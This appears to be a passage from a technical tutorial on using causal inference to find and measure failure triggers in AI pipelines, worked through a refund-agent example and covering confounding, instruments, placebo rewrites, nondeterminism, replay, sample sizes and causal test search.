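The tester estimates the effect of scans on garbling, then the effect of garbling on refunds while adjusting for the format, and combines them:

$$P(F{=}1 \mid do(S{=}s)) = \sum_m P(M{=}m \mid S{=}s) \sum_{s'} P(F{=}1 \mid M{=}m, S{=}s')\,P(S{=}s')$$

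For example, suppose half of all invoices are scans, and the reader garbles the date on 40% of scans and 10% of text files. Among scans, 30% of runs end in a wrong refund when the date is garbled and 15% when it is intact. Among text files, the rates are 20% and 5%. The raw failure rates are 21% for scans and 6.5% for text files, a gap of 14.5 points. Averaged over the two formats, a garbled date leads to a wrong refund 25% of the time and an intact one 10% of the time. Making every invoice a scan would give a failure rate of 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10% = 16%, and making every invoice a text file would give 11.5%. The effect of format is 4.5 points, less than a third of the raw gap.

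A pipeline can log many intermediate outputs, so a candidate for M is easy to find, but the conditions are harder to meet. For example, if complicated orders also have crowded invoices, which the reader misreads in any format, the hidden variable influences M directly and the calculation is wrong.

Another method uses an instrument, which is a variable that changes the suspected trigger but has no other connection to the failure. More exactly, it must influence the trigger, affect the failure only through the trigger, and share no unrecorded cause with the failure. Suppose the upload page shows a camera button to a random half of customers. Of those who see the button, 60% send a scan and 11% receive a wrong refund. Of the others, 40% send a scan and 10% receive a wrong refund. The effect of a scan is then

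$$\frac{P(F{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(F{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)}{P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)} = \frac{0.11 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.40} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points, where Z = 1 means that the customer saw the button. This is the average effect for all customers if scans have the same effect on everyone. If the effect varies, the tester needs a further assumption, such as that the button never discourages anyone from sending a scan. The ratio is then the average effect for the customers whose choice the button changed.

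Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, tried an instrumental variable on CARLA, a driving simulator, to find out whether a newer version took more computing time per simulated second. The numbers of pedestrians and other vehicles affect both simulated time and computing time, but the logs don't normally include them. The researchers used route length as the instrument, since a longer route takes more simulated time and therefore more computing time. To check the results, they also obtained the traffic numbers by changing or inspecting the driving systems' code, and adjusted for them directly.

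Measured against the estimates from direct adjustment, the estimates made with the instrument had a median error of 0.31 seconds of computing time per simulated second, while those made with no adjustment had an error of 0.001. Traffic evidently caused very little confounding. One of the two driving systems always ran with 120 other vehicles and at most one pedestrian, so there was almost nothing to adjust for. The instrument therefore made the estimates worse, though a tester without the traffic data could not have known this.

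The instrument indicated that all four driving agents ran slower on the newer version, and direct adjustment gave the same result for three of them. For the fourth, the 95% confidence intervals were 6.88 to 7.44 seconds on the old version and 7.40 to 8.23 on the new one. Foster and colleagues counted this agent as passing because the intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. By a rough calculation, the gap of 0.65 seconds is about two and a half standard errors, so a direct test of the difference would have found a slowdown.

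### Graphs that leave no route

Sometimes no calculation can recover the effect. In the simplest case, S has an arrow to F, a hidden variable U influences both, and the logs record only S and F. One possible model is the example from the first section, where S and F both copy U, so scans have no effect. In another, S copies U but F copies S, so scans completely determine the outcome. If U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, half the runs in either model have a scan and fail, and the other half have no scan and don't fail, so the two models produce the same logs. But if the tester sets S = 1, half the runs fail in the first model and all of them fail in the second.

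*Controls* gives a less obvious case, in which adjusting for a recorded variable and leaving it alone both give the wrong answer. In the refund pipeline, it could arise as follows. Some customers have a careless office, which makes both scans and conflicting dates more common. Complicated orders make both conflicting dates and planner mistakes more common. Conflicting dates also cause wrong refunds themselves, and the logs record neither the office nor the complexity of the order. Without adjustment for conflicting dates, this back-door path is open:

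$$\text{scan} \leftarrow \text{office} \to \text{conflicting dates} \to \text{wrong refund}$$

Adjusting for conflicting dates closes that path but opens another, on which they are a collider:

$$\text{scan} \leftarrow \text{office} \to \text{conflicting dates} \leftarrow \text{complexity} \to \text{wrong refund}$$

The tester could solve the problem by recording which office sent the request, which blocks both paths, or by choosing the invoice format at random.

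Ma and Eisty point out that hidden states and partly observed runs make it hard to verify that the logs include every confounder. If an experiment is impossible, the tester can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. One measure Clark and colleagues mention is the E-value. For a ratio R between two failure rates, it is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

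The raw failure rates of 17% for scans and 8% for text files give R = 2.125 and E = 3.7. A confounder that is equally associated with scans and failures could explain the whole gap only if both risk ratios were at least 3.7. Account type meets this requirement because business accounts send 80% of the scans but only 20% of the text files, a ratio of 4, and their requests fail four times as often as consumer requests. A tester who had no record of account type should ask whether the logs might be missing a confounder that strong.

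### Overlap

Besides recording the right confounders, the logs must contain the comparisons the tester needs. This requirement, called overlap, is that every compared condition occurs in every subgroup, or P(S = s | A = a) > 0 for every format s and account type a. If all business customers sent scans, the logs couldn't show how often the pipeline would fail on their text files. Estimates are also unstable when a condition is rare in a subgroup. If only 5 of 1,000 business runs had text files, one more failure among those 5 would raise the estimated failure rate for business text files by 20 points and the adjusted rate for all text files by 10.

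Conventional software often has such gaps. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold found in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* (2011) that their approach works better when the tests that execute a statement resemble those that don't, and when both kinds exist among the tests that reach the relevant branch. They matched similar tests to deal with differences between the two groups, and estimated the missing outcomes when one group was absent. In *The Importance of Being Positive in Causal Statistical Fault Localization* (2015), Bai, Sun and Podgurski distinguish structural gaps, where a combination cannot occur, from random gaps, where it could have occurred but didn't. They proved that, of the two, only random gaps can harm the linear model described above, but a tester can fill a random gap by running the missing combination.

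Dividing the data more finely makes gaps more likely, as a second study of Covasim by Clark and colleagues shows. They wanted to estimate from existing runs how the transmissibility of the virus affected total infections in each location. Each location had 30 runs, all with similar transmissibility, because the researchers had assigned it one main variant of the virus. They compared three analyses with the results of the full experiment of 9,360 runs:

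| Analysis | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Each location separately | 51.5% |
| All locations together, with no adjustment | 20% |
| All locations together, adjusted for susceptibility and for household, school and workplace contacts | 5.5% |

Analysing each location separately removes all confounding by location, but it requires extrapolating far beyond the transmissibility values in that location's runs. Adjusting for susceptibility and contacts lets the analysis also use runs from similar locations. With this method, about 200 runs were enough to reduce the error to roughly 6%.

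The improvement over the unadjusted analysis may have little to do with confounding. Clark and colleagues assigned variants to locations at random, so transmissibility had no systematic connection with age or contacts. Much of the improvement probably came from letting the effect vary between locations, since the unadjusted analysis gave every location the same effect. To choose the shape of the regression curve, the researchers varied each input separately and observed the infections. A tester who can't run the system would need to get this information elsewhere.

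Foster and colleagues show that a regression can give wrong estimates if it leaves out an interaction, which occurs when the combined effect of several conditions differs from the sum of their separate effects. CARLA's public leaderboard creates an interaction by calculating a driving score as the product of a penalty for infractions, the share of the route completed and the share of it driven inside the lane. A regression that included the interaction exactly recovered every penalty it could estimate, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.65 for hitting an object. Without the interaction, the estimates for one trained driving agent were 0.48 and 0.54, so two tests failed even though the scoring code was correct.

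Another of their tests required much less careful data. The researchers ran the same scenarios with two car models, and both trained agents drove worse in the one they had not been trained on, which lowered the penalty multiplier by about 0.11. They then kept only half the data, so that no scenario appeared with both cars. The estimates hardly changed, at 0.115 and 0.102, evidently because the scenarios for the two cars were similar enough to compare as groups.

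### Logs that contain only failures

A team may save storage by keeping detailed logs of failed runs and deleting the rest. In the example with 2,000 requests, this would leave 250 runs, of which 170 (68%) have scans. The team couldn't tell from this whether scans are correlated with failure without knowing how common scans are among all requests. If 68% of all requests also had scans, there would be no correlation.

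A random sample of all requests, recording only account type and invoice format, would show how common scans are within each account type. Scans make up 80% of business requests and 80% of failed business requests (160 of 200). For consumers, both figures are 20%. Within each account type, scans are no more common among failures than among all requests, so the tester reaches the same conclusion as before without keeping the full logs.

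Keeping only failures can also create correlations between conditions that are independent. Suppose conflicting dates and an outdated policy passage each occur in 10% of requests, independently of each other, and either one always causes a wrong refund, while nothing else does. Every failed run without an outdated passage has conflicting dates, because otherwise it would have succeeded, but only 10% of failed runs with an outdated passage have them. A tester who saw only these failures might conclude that an outdated passage prevents conflicting dates. The failure is a collider, and keeping only failed runs has the same effect as adjusting for it. The same problem arises when a log leaves out runs that timed out or that the customer cancelled, if the conditions under study make those outcomes more likely.

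### Necessary and sufficient triggers

So far the effects have been averages, but a tester may want to know how often a trigger makes the difference in an individual run. Suppose an experiment on the same mix of requests finds that 25% fail when the tester makes the dates conflict and 12.5% fail when the tester makes them agree. The average effect is 12.5 points. Each run belongs to one of four groups, according to what would happen with each kind of date:

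| With conflicting dates | With consistent dates | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | Wrong refund | a |
| Wrong refund | Correct refund | b |
| Correct refund | Wrong refund | c |
| Correct refund | Correct refund | 1 − a − b − c |

In group b, conflicting dates are both necessary and sufficient for the failure, meaning that the run fails with them and succeeds without them. The experiment shows that a + b = 25% and a + c = 12.5%, so b = 12.5% + c. It does not show how large c is. If conflicting dates never prevent a failure, then c = 0 and b = 12.5%. At the other extreme, c = 12.5%, a = 0 and b = 25%. The share of runs in which the dates are necessary and sufficient is therefore between 12.5% and 25%. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general bounds, which for failure rates p₁ with the condition and p₀ without it are

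$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

Conflicting dates could prevent some wrong refunds. A planner that detects a conflict may check the invoice and find a wrong amount that it would otherwise have missed.

Ordinary logs can sometimes show that conflicting dates prevent some failures. If conflicting dates never did so, the failure rate in ordinary use would have to lie between 12.5% and 25%, since each request has one kind of date or the other. Suppose the rate were only 9%. Then at least 25% − 9% = 16% of runs would succeed in ordinary use but fail if the tester made the dates conflict. All of those runs belong to group b, so b would be at least 16% and c at least 3.5%. This comparison is valid only if the logs and the experiment cover the same mix of requests, which later sections discuss.

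The same uncertainty affects claims about a particular failure. If a run failed after the tester made the dates conflict, the probability that it would have succeeded with consistent dates is b divided by 25%, which could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A larger experiment would measure the two failure rates more precisely, but it would not narrow this range, because a tester can observe each run's outcome under only one of the two conditions. Küçük and colleagues explain this limitation, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

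A tester can rerun the same software request with different dates, and if the system is deterministic, the second run shows what would have happened with those dates. A language model, however, makes new random choices on each run, so the second run may succeed because of the corrected dates or by luck. Reusing the same random numbers makes the comparison repeatable, but the result still depends on the sampling procedure. Changing the dates changes the model's probabilities for each word, and different procedures can turn the same random number into different words. Two procedures can therefore have identical failure rates but give different results for whether this particular run would have failed with the corrected dates.

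## Changing inputs and measuring effects when components are learned

Experiments avoid many of the problems with logs, but they have two difficulties when components are learned. An edit to a text seldom changes only what the tester meant to change, and a language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | Question it answers |
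|---|---|---|
| Set an input feature | Replace a text-file invoice with a scan of it | How much does this feature change the failure rate, by any route through the system? |
| Replace a message between components or a tool's result | Overwrite the delivery date in the reader's text | What do the later components do with this message, whatever produced it? |
| Edit the context | Delete an earlier note from the planner's history | Does the planner's decision depend on that note? |
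| Swap a component | Run the planner on another language model | Would a different component have failed with the same material? |
| Redraw a step | Run the same planner again with nothing changed | How much did the outcome depend on chance at this step? |

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, implements the last four for language-model agents, with separate operations for an agent's action and a tool's result.

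The first two kinds of change can make the same problem look more or less serious. Suppose a wrong date in the reader's text raises the failure rate by 30 points when the tester inserts it. If the reader makes that mistake in one request out of a thousand, it causes only 3 wrong refunds per 10,000 requests. Because the tester supplies the date, the experiment can't measure how often the reader gets it wrong. An experiment that changes the invoices and leaves the reader alone does account for how often the mistake occurs.

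Swapping a component is the least precise change in the table. A new model for the planner differs from the old one in knowledge, writing style and tool use. If the failure rate falls, the tester knows that the choice of model matters but not which of the model's properties made the difference.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Ma and Eisty list two assumptions behind experiments on software. The change must set the intended variable without side effects, and the tester must specify it clearly and apply it the same way every time. Changing the number of passages the retriever returns easily meets both assumptions, because that number is a single setting in a configuration file, but the assumptions are harder to meet when changing text.

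Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle came on the 3rd and doesn't heat." The tester asks a language model to rewrite the message so that it contains conflicting dates, and the model returns, "I was delighted when my kettle arrived on the 3rd, but unfortunately it does not heat. Your tracking page shows delivery on the 13th." The new message is also longer and more polite, and it mentions a tracking page. If such rewrites raise the failure rate from 10% to 25%, the 15-point increase is the combined effect of all these changes. Language models often make extra changes like these when rewriting. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, cites evidence that their text tends to have a more positive tone than human writing, and warns that this shift could even turn an argument against something into one for it.

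Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every edit to a prompt changes more than one thing, because a variable such as a patient's gender can reach the model only through particular words. As with total cholesterol, different edits can give a variable the same value but have different effects. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they reworded a single sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure is not enough to show gender bias.

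Edits to images have similar side effects. Printing an invoice and scanning it can also tilt the page, lower the resolution and remove the margin. If the tester's office scanner is better than the customers' phone cameras, the experiment will understate the harm that customers' scans do. Pasting a new date into a picture of an invoice may leave a patch that is sharper than its surroundings, and the reader may fail because of the patch rather than the date. The tester can check for this by cutting out the original date and pasting it back in the same way.

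### Placebo rewrites

Pasting the old date back is a placebo. The tester can make one for text by having the model rewrite a second set of messages to the same extent but keep their dates consistent. Suppose the pipeline pays wrong refunds for 10% of the original messages, 12.5% of the placebo rewrites and 25% of the rewrites with conflicting dates. Rewriting alone then accounts for 2.5 points of the 15-point increase. The other 12.5 points are the effect of conflicting dates, at least in messages that a model has rewritten.

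The placebo should change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that a small Llama model changed rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. They had a model write paraphrases meant to change the same share of tokens as each edit. For edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. For edits above 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and all the others changed too little. One edit needed 222 changes to a text of 58 tokens, which no paraphrase could match.

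Yang and colleagues used these placebos to repeat an earlier study that had found medical advice from language models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, with three yes-or-no questions about care. They edited the descriptions in four ways: switching the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful ones such as exclamations. They used five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests, of which 5 found a larger effect than the placebo's. All 5 were for colourful language on the smaller model, where the placebos were often smaller than the edits.

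A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tried it on a question where the answer had to change. They switched the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than with paraphrases. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't matter to this question, had no clear effect. These checks show that the test detects very large effects, but they provide little evidence about whether it detects moderate ones, which 100 descriptions may be too few to reveal. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which inflates the placebo's effect and makes the real edit's effect harder to distinguish from it.

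A tester looking for triggers should also record the direction of each change. Suppose a placebo and an edit each reverse the outcome of 10% of runs. If the placebo's reversals are split evenly between the two directions and the edit's all go from correct to wrong, only the edit raises the failure rate, by 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues measured direction in an experiment on biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by about 0.5. The models were usually so certain that this hardly ever changed the answer. For the larger model, switching the gender changed the answer 0.7 percentage points more often than the placebo did.

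On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on the larger Llama model. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes could be distinguished from the placebo paraphrases. The tests compared only how far the answers moved, not in which direction. The paraphrases may have moved the answers just as far but in both directions, in which case the demographic effect would be real.

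### Rewriting twice

Another remedy is to put both versions through the rewriting model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They used it to measure how much an attribute such as length or a positive tone raises the score. Their rewriting model, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typing errors too, whatever attribute they told it to change. So they had it rewrite each text a second time to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites, both of which had the typing errors corrected.

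For messages x with consistent dates, let Re(x, d) be a rewrite of x in which the dates conflict (d = 1) or agree (d = 0), and let F be 1 for a wrong refund. The estimated effect is the average of

$$F(\text{Re}(x,1)) - F(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x,1),\,0)).$$

Reber and colleagues tried the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of beginning with a vowel, which they knew should be about zero. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives no effect. As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero and those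 from double rewrites stayed close to it.

The proof that the method works assumes, first, that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and, second, that their effect adds to the effect of the attribute. Conflicting dates probably violate the first assumption, because adding a second date makes a message longer and removing it makes the message shorter. Rewriting twice would cancel the effect of the corrected spelling but not the effect of the difference in length. The second assumption fails if, for example, the planner detects a conflict more often in a tidy message than in an untidy one.

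### Matched templates and human checks

For conflicting dates, a template is simpler than any rewrite. The tester adds a sentence to every message, using "The tracking page says it was delivered on the 3rd" in one version and "on the 13th" in the other, so that the two versions differ only in that date. The result applies only to messages with this kind of sentence, so the tester should write a few dozen different sentences and choose among them at random.

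Researchers who study how text affects language models have taken a similar approach. For the *CEBaB* (2022) dataset, people edited restaurant reviews. An editor might change "average" to "above average" in "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and leave the rest alone. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports that these edits expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, and that five people rated each one. The ratings show that clean edits are hard to make. One editor removed every opinion about the food from a review, leaving "Every request was honored and very friendly staff," but two of the five readers still thought it praised the food.

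Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate both a text and its counterpart instead of editing one to make the other. They wrote causal models for three kinds of text: patients' accounts of their symptoms, personal statements by job applicants, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. A program draws values for at least eight variables, such as age and education, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a template taken from real texts, and some invented facts about the text's author. To make the counterpart, the program changes one variable and recalculates every variable that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new text from the updated values with the same template and facts.

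Because the change spreads through the causal model, comparing the pair measures a total effect. For example, changing an applicant's gender can also change the education and work experience in the statement. Replacing "he" with "she" changes neither and comes closer to measuring a direct effect. A tester of the refund pipeline faces the same choice with account type. Changing only the account label shows whether the planner treats business customers differently. Generating a typical business request would also increase the number of scans and conflicting dates.

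LIBERTy casts some doubt on edits by language models. Toker and colleagues found that these edits predicted the effect of a change with an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, where zero is perfect. Matching looks for the most similar existing text that has the changed attribute. Earlier researchers had found that edits predicted better than matching on CEBaB, where people made the reference texts by editing short reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that models are good at imitating how people make such edits. LIBERTy may favour matching, since the texts that matching searches come from the same generator as the reference texts.

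Whatever the method, people should read a sample of the edited messages before the pipeline processes them. They can record whether the dates conflict and whether anything else has changed, ideally without knowing which version they are reading. The tester should discard bad pairs at this stage, because someone who knows the outcomes may be quicker to find fault with pairs that gave unwelcome results.

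### Edits the component would never meet

A clean edit can still produce an input that the component would never receive in use. If a tester deletes the reader's whole output, the planner receives an invoice with no text, which may never happen in practice. If the tester changes the delivery date but not the dispatch date, the order may seem to have arrived before it left the warehouse. The planner's response to such a record is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary refunds. Ma and Eisty note that many studies depend on changes that may conflict with the system's own constraints and produce unrealistic cases.

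One way to avoid this is to take replacements from the logs. To give the planner a garbled date, for example, the tester can copy a misreading that the reader has produced on a similar invoice. Lyu and colleagues instead have a language model write realistic errors into agents' documents. With either method, the tester can check the edited messages by mixing them with genuine ones and asking a colleague to pick them out. If the colleague does no better than chance, obvious artefacts are unlikely, although a model may react to features that people don't notice.

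Unusual combinations can still be worth testing. The earlier experiment paired the query "money back" with the current policy, a pair that never occurs in the logs, and showed how the planner responds to each policy. To predict how many refunds will go wrong, the tester also needs to know how often each combination occurs.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the causal model, these draws are part of the planner's noise term, so each request has a probability of failure under each condition. An edit's effect is the change in that probability. The temperature setting controls how often the model draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the noise should disappear.

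Hosted models vary in their output for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

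The variation comes from changes in the order of additions combined with rounding, since the same additions in the same order always give the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a short program that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets identical answers. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that the main cause is the changing load on the server. According to slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs, but all 1,000 runs gave the same output once the researchers made the calculation independent of the batch.

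The output for a request can also vary when it is the only request on the server. Many servers store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), requests sent one at a time gave exactly the same outputs with this storage turned off, but could give different outputs with it turned on. The first run of a message has nothing to reuse and later runs do, so a tester who runs all the original messages before all the edited ones may be comparing two states of the server. Running the versions in random order avoids this.

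These small differences probably matter most where the planner is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but very little near 0 or 1. The same variation affects any language model that judges whether a refund was right. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that automated judges and regression tests both rely on outputs being repeatable at temperature zero.

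Teams that run their own models can remove much of the variation, but the models then run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. *Same Request, Different Answer* objects that LMSYS measured this with stored calculations turned off, so the figure leaves out part of the slowdown a busy server would see.

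### What a replay has to record

Replay restores a recorded run up to a chosen step and then runs the system forward from there. To replay the refund pipeline from the planner's decision, the tester needs a record of:

- everything the planner received, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages
- the results of earlier tool calls, the retrieved passages and the date on which the run took place
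- the versions of the policy index and of every component
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed, which is the number that starts the random draws

The name of a hosted model is not enough to identify it, because providers can update the model behind the name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI returns a system fingerprint that helps track such changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding or the batch. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting, according to Shah, who therefore reports how often a replay repeats the recorded action.

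A replay must also keep the refund tool from paying out real money again. The tester can return the tool's recorded response instead, but this works only until the run differs from the recording. If an edit leads the planner to look up another order, the recording has no result for that call, so the tester needs a simulated order system to supply one.

An exact replay helps find errors in ordinary code, but it does not measure a failure rate. On a deterministic server, a hundred replays with the same seed all give the same outcome, so they are no more informative than one run. To estimate a rate, the tester has to let the random draws vary. LIBERTy's pairs may be less exact than intended, because Toker and colleagues rely on temperature zero to keep everything but the chosen variable fixed, and the output of a hosted model like GPT-4o may still vary at that setting.

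### How many runs to make

Suppose a tester expects 12.5% of runs to fail when the dates agree and 25% when they conflict. To detect a difference between failure rates p₀ and p₁, the approximate number of runs needed under each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 12.5% and 25% takes about 149 runs per condition. For 1% and 2%, it takes about 2,300, although the failure rate doubles in both cases. Rare failures need more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

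The formula assumes that every run is independent. Running 30 messages 10 times each gives 300 runs, but some messages are harder than others, so runs of the same message tend to have the same outcome. If the correlation between two runs of the same message is ρ, and each message is run m times, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. The tester would learn more about ordinary traffic by running 300 different messages once each, while repeated runs are better for learning how the system handles a particular message.

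Testing both versions of each message can save runs, because a difficult message is then difficult in both conditions. The saving depends on how often the two outcomes differ. If conflicting dates turn a correct refund into a wrong one for 12.5% of messages and change nothing else, about 60 pairs are enough, or 120 runs instead of 298. If the failures come entirely from the planner's random draws, the two runs in a pair are independent, and the tester needs about 155 pairs, or 310 runs, which saves nothing.

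When a component's decision is a single word, the tester may be able to read its probability directly. If an edit lowers the probability of "pay" from 0.95 to 0.85, most runs still end in "pay", so a tester who only counts answers needs many runs to notice the change. Yang and colleagues found in simulations that measures based on such probabilities detected effects far more reliably than counts of changed answers. The probability-based measures can't be used for long free-form answers or with models whose providers don't reveal the probabilities.

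A system can pass every test run and still have a nonzero failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a wrong refund, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at that confidence level. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

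### Rerunning without an edit

Suppose the pipeline has paid a wrong refund and the tester suspects a misleading note in the planner's history. The tester deletes the note, replays the run from that point 10 times, and gets 5 correct refunds. If this request fails only 60% of the time with the note in place, 40% of replays would have succeeded without the edit, so deleting the note raised the success rate by 10 percentage points rather than 50.

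The missing comparison is an unchanged rerun, a replay with nothing edited. It should start from the same step as the edited replay, because starting earlier would also resample the steps in between. Ten runs are far too few to tell 50% success from 40%. If the edit did nothing and the success rate stayed at 40%, there would still be a 37% chance of 5 or more successes in 10 replays. By the formula above, telling the two rates apart takes about 385 edited replays and 385 unchanged ones.

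The control matters most when the tester starts from failed runs, as people who repair systems usually do. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 5% chance of failing, and 50 of them fail. If the tester makes a useless edit to those 50 and runs them again, about 47 or 48 will succeed. The edit would appear to have a 95% repair rate only because the original failures happened by chance.

Rerunning an unchanged prompt measures only the variation that occurs when the text stays the same, so it cannot replace a placebo edit. Yang and colleagues also compared their four edits with repeated runs of the unedited prompts. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than chance did, but 12 of those 14 effects were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, and the one with paraphrases was stricter, so the placebo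 may not account for the whole drop from 14 effects to 2. In the refund example, the tester could replace the suspect note with a harmless rewording of it. If the rewording raised the success rate from 40% to 47%, deleting the note would have gained only 3 points more than rewording it.

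## Searching for failing conditions with a causal model

A tester who already suspects that conflicting dates cause failures can measure their effect with a few hundred runs. Finding a trigger that nobody suspects is harder, since inputs combine in far more ways than anyone can test. The tester can screen thousands of possible tests with a surrogate model, a fast model that predicts a test's outcome without running the system, and then run only the most promising ones. Some researchers use a causal model as the surrogate, because the tester wants to know what will happen after changing an input, and a correlation may no longer hold after the change.

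### How CART chooses tests

Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a search program called CART, which looks for traffic scenarios that make a simulated self-driving car violate safety requirements. Each scenario is a list of input values, such as the road type, the weather and the car's target speed. After running a scenario, CART records outputs such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The scenario violates a requirement if the matching output falls below a threshold. One round of the search goes as follows:

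1. Learn a causal graph from all the tests in the database, and fit a function that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
2. Take the best tests so far, as many as there are requirements.
3. For each of these tests, choose one input to change. Half the time, CART picks the input with the most arrows to outputs, and otherwise it picks one at random.
4. For every possible value of that input, simulate the intervention in the causal model by drawing 1,000 samples and averaging the predicted outputs.
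5. Run only the new test with the highest predicted fitness, which is a score for how close the outputs are to violations.
6. Add the results to the database and start again.

The fitness of a test s is

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U}\bigl(1 - m(y_j)\bigr),$$

where U is the set of requirements that no test has violated yet, y<sub>j</sub> is the output for requirement j, and m rescales that output to lie between 0 (the most dangerous) and 1. As the search succeeds, U shrinks, so this version of the score favours new kinds of violation. A second version always averages over all the requirements, which favours violations of any kind, including repeats.

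### One round on the refund pipeline

Suppose the refund pipeline is required to pay the correct refund at least 90% of the time and to answer within a minute. Because the planner makes random choices, the tester runs each request 50 times and records two outputs, the share of correct refunds and the share of the minute left when the answer arrives. Both already lie between 0 and 1, and lower values are worse.

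The database contains 100 requests with randomly chosen features. From these, the program learns that the invoice format affects the refund, the number of policy passages affects the time, and the dates affect both. It finds no arrow from the signature block to either output.

One of the best requests so far has a scan and a single delivery date. The program varies the dates, which have the most arrows to outputs, and uses the model to evaluate each option.

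| Dates in the message | Predicted correct refunds | Predicted time left | Predicted fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 98% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Two dates that agree | 98% | 54% | 0.24 |
| Two dates that conflict | 78% | 40% | 0.41 |

The fitness in the last row is (0.22 + 0.60)/2 = 0.41. The tester runs only this request and gets 34 correct refunds out of 50, or 68%, which violates the first requirement. After that, the fitness counts only the time limit.

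The model predicted 78% because it averaged over scans and text files. With conflicting dates, the pipeline pays correctly 68% of the time for scans and 88% for text files, and half the requests in the database have scans. CART averages in a similar way, because it draws the road type from its distribution when it sets the target speed. Averaging can hide interactions. If a third of the requests in the database have conflicting dates, the model would predict that a scan adds about 7 points to the failure rate, although it adds 20 points for requests with conflicting dates and nothing for the others. Holding the request's other features fixed during the simulation would avoid the problem.

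### The experiment on a driving system

Giamattei and colleagues tested CART on the driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario had 16 inputs, and Pylot had to meet six requirements: follow the centre of the lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, obey traffic rules, and reach the destination in time. They compared CART with random search and with three evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best tests so far. One of these, SAMOTA, also uses surrogate models to choose which tests to run. Each technique had 20 two-hour sessions for each version of the fitness score. Random search uses no score, so it had 20 sessions in total.

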